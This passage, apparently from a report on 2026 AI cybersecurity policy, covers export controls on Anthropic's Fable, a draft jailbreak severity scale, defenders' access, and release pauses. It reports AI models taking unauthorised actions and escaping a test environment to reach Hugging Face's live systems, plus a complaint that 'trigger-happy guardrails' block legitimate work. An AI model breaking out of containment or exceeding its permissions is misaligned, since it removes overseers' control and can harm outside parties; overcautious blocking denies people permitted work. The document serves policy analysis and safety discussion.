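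Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave the main public explanation in July. When members of Congress asked him about reports of Jassy's warning, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Senator Mark Warner had already asked whether hostility to Anthropic was behind the order, according to CyberScoop, but the public evidence doesn't settle that question.

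Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. They sort users by nationality, so they would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while excluding a hospital in an allied country.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

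- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the method

If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. In Riegler and colleagues' summary, this happens when a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have scored highly, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

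The June jailbreak scores zero under this rule, based on Anthropic's evidence. An agreed rule might have settled that dispute in days. The rule also accounts for the work of human checking. If a public model produces 200 reports and an expert has to find the one that is real, the model needs expert help, so its result isn't equivalent.

The scoring method accounts less well for price. In the earlier invented example of marginal risk, an exploit costs $2,000 with an old model and $71 with a new one. An attacker can run the old model's 200 attempts in parallel, so they take no longer than one attempt. If software checks the results, the old model meets all the conditions, and a jailbreak of the new model scores zero even though it cuts the price by 96%.

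A jailbreak's score can also depend on which flaw is used to demonstrate it. If someone demonstrates a jailbreak of Mythos on a flaw that GPT-5.4 can also exploit, assessors who look only at that flaw would score the jailbreak zero. They would not check whether the same method gets Mythos to exploit the many flaws that GPT-5.4 cannot.

The condition about harnesses can make a jailbreak look too serious for attackers who are already well equipped. AgentFlow's elaborate harness found ten Chrome zero-days with an open-weight model. If a jailbroken model could find the same flaws from a simple request, the open model would probably not match it in the comparison, because it too would get only a simple request. The jailbreak would then score above zero, even though a well-equipped attacker would gain little from it. The higher score would be right for an attacker who has no harness.

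Assessors could fix much of this by comparing the cost per success across a fixed set of easy and hard targets, but a moving baseline would still hide gradual change. The draft lets them raise a level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but never lower it. It is unclear whether they could raise a zero, since the assessment is supposed to stop there. The companies writing the scale would also use it to judge their own products, so outside assessors would make its scores more credible.

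### Defenders without access

On 15 June, 76 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by Pixelmind AI, they argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. One of them, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, wrote that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

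The R Street Institute makes the same case against limiting access to chosen partners. A bank and an attacker may have the same model, but the bank can also search its own private source code, and each flaw it fixes is permanently removed. A scheme that admits a few hundred organisations favours large companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Landolt and colleagues' analysis supports vetted access, because defenders who get a model at the same time as attackers need longer to use it.

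R Street also argues that attackers lose little when a developer withholds a model, because open models already find many of the same flaws. The two arguments are in tension, because excluded defenders and attackers who are limited to the same older models should either both lose a little or both lose a lot. To show that withholding does net harm, critics have to explain why defenders lose more. Attackers may find substitutes sooner, as Commey's analysis allows. But attackers may also lose more than defenders, because older models are better at finding flaws, which is what defenders need most, than at building exploits for well-protected software.

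Small firms may already have good enough tools. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, says that companies without Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities". AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. This is weak evidence about which is better, since we don't know how long anyone searched with either, but it shows that a defender without Mythos can find flaws that Mythos users missed.

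Many smaller companies lack the staff to run such a harness and act on the results. Axios cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in about a quarter of those incidents. In the other three quarters, better password and access controls would probably have helped more than a stronger model for finding flaws.

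Open-source maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, so giving them a better way to find flaws could add to the backlog. But many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release, and maintainers outside the project don't get that help.

The harm from access restrictions is least predictable for other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied states lost access to Fable in June without warning or any contractual remedy. They suggest that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool resources with their neighbours. They accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. American companies also faced uncertainty. While the controls were in force, the administration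 asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

Fable's return did not restore everything defenders had lost. Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that block legitimate work and waste computing time. She also argued that the controls had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down, though nineteen days is too short to tell. Her company helps others manage vulnerabilities, so she has the expertise to judge the restrictions but also needs the tools they limit.

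### Use inside the company

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's most capable models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a zero-day vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to much of the press describing the models as having gone rogue, because this shifts attention from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers contain and use models, while regulators focus on the terms of public release.

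Anthropic had similar trouble. It paused some training for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the models involved were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

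Withholding a model can increase the risk of a damaging escape if the developer keeps testing it. Developers turn off a model's safeguards to test whether it is too dangerous to release, and an escape would do the most damage during those tests. A developer that runs more of these tests while withholding a model therefore needs stronger isolation than one that stops using the model.

### The release pause of November 2026

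Anthropic decided in June that filters made Fable 5 safe enough to sell widely, but in the autumn it began withholding models again. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

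Amodei also announced two delays separate from this one. Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring, which addresses the risk inside the company. It had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to expect the delays to cost the company much.

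OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Much of the early criticism concerned the speed of AI development, not the release pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Dario Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The statistician Olle Häggström was harsher about Amodei's promise not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI during its first 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he called it "so lame I can hardly find words for it".

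Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the public release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had asked for much the same after the June order. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own products. But he doubts any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring those risks is so immature.
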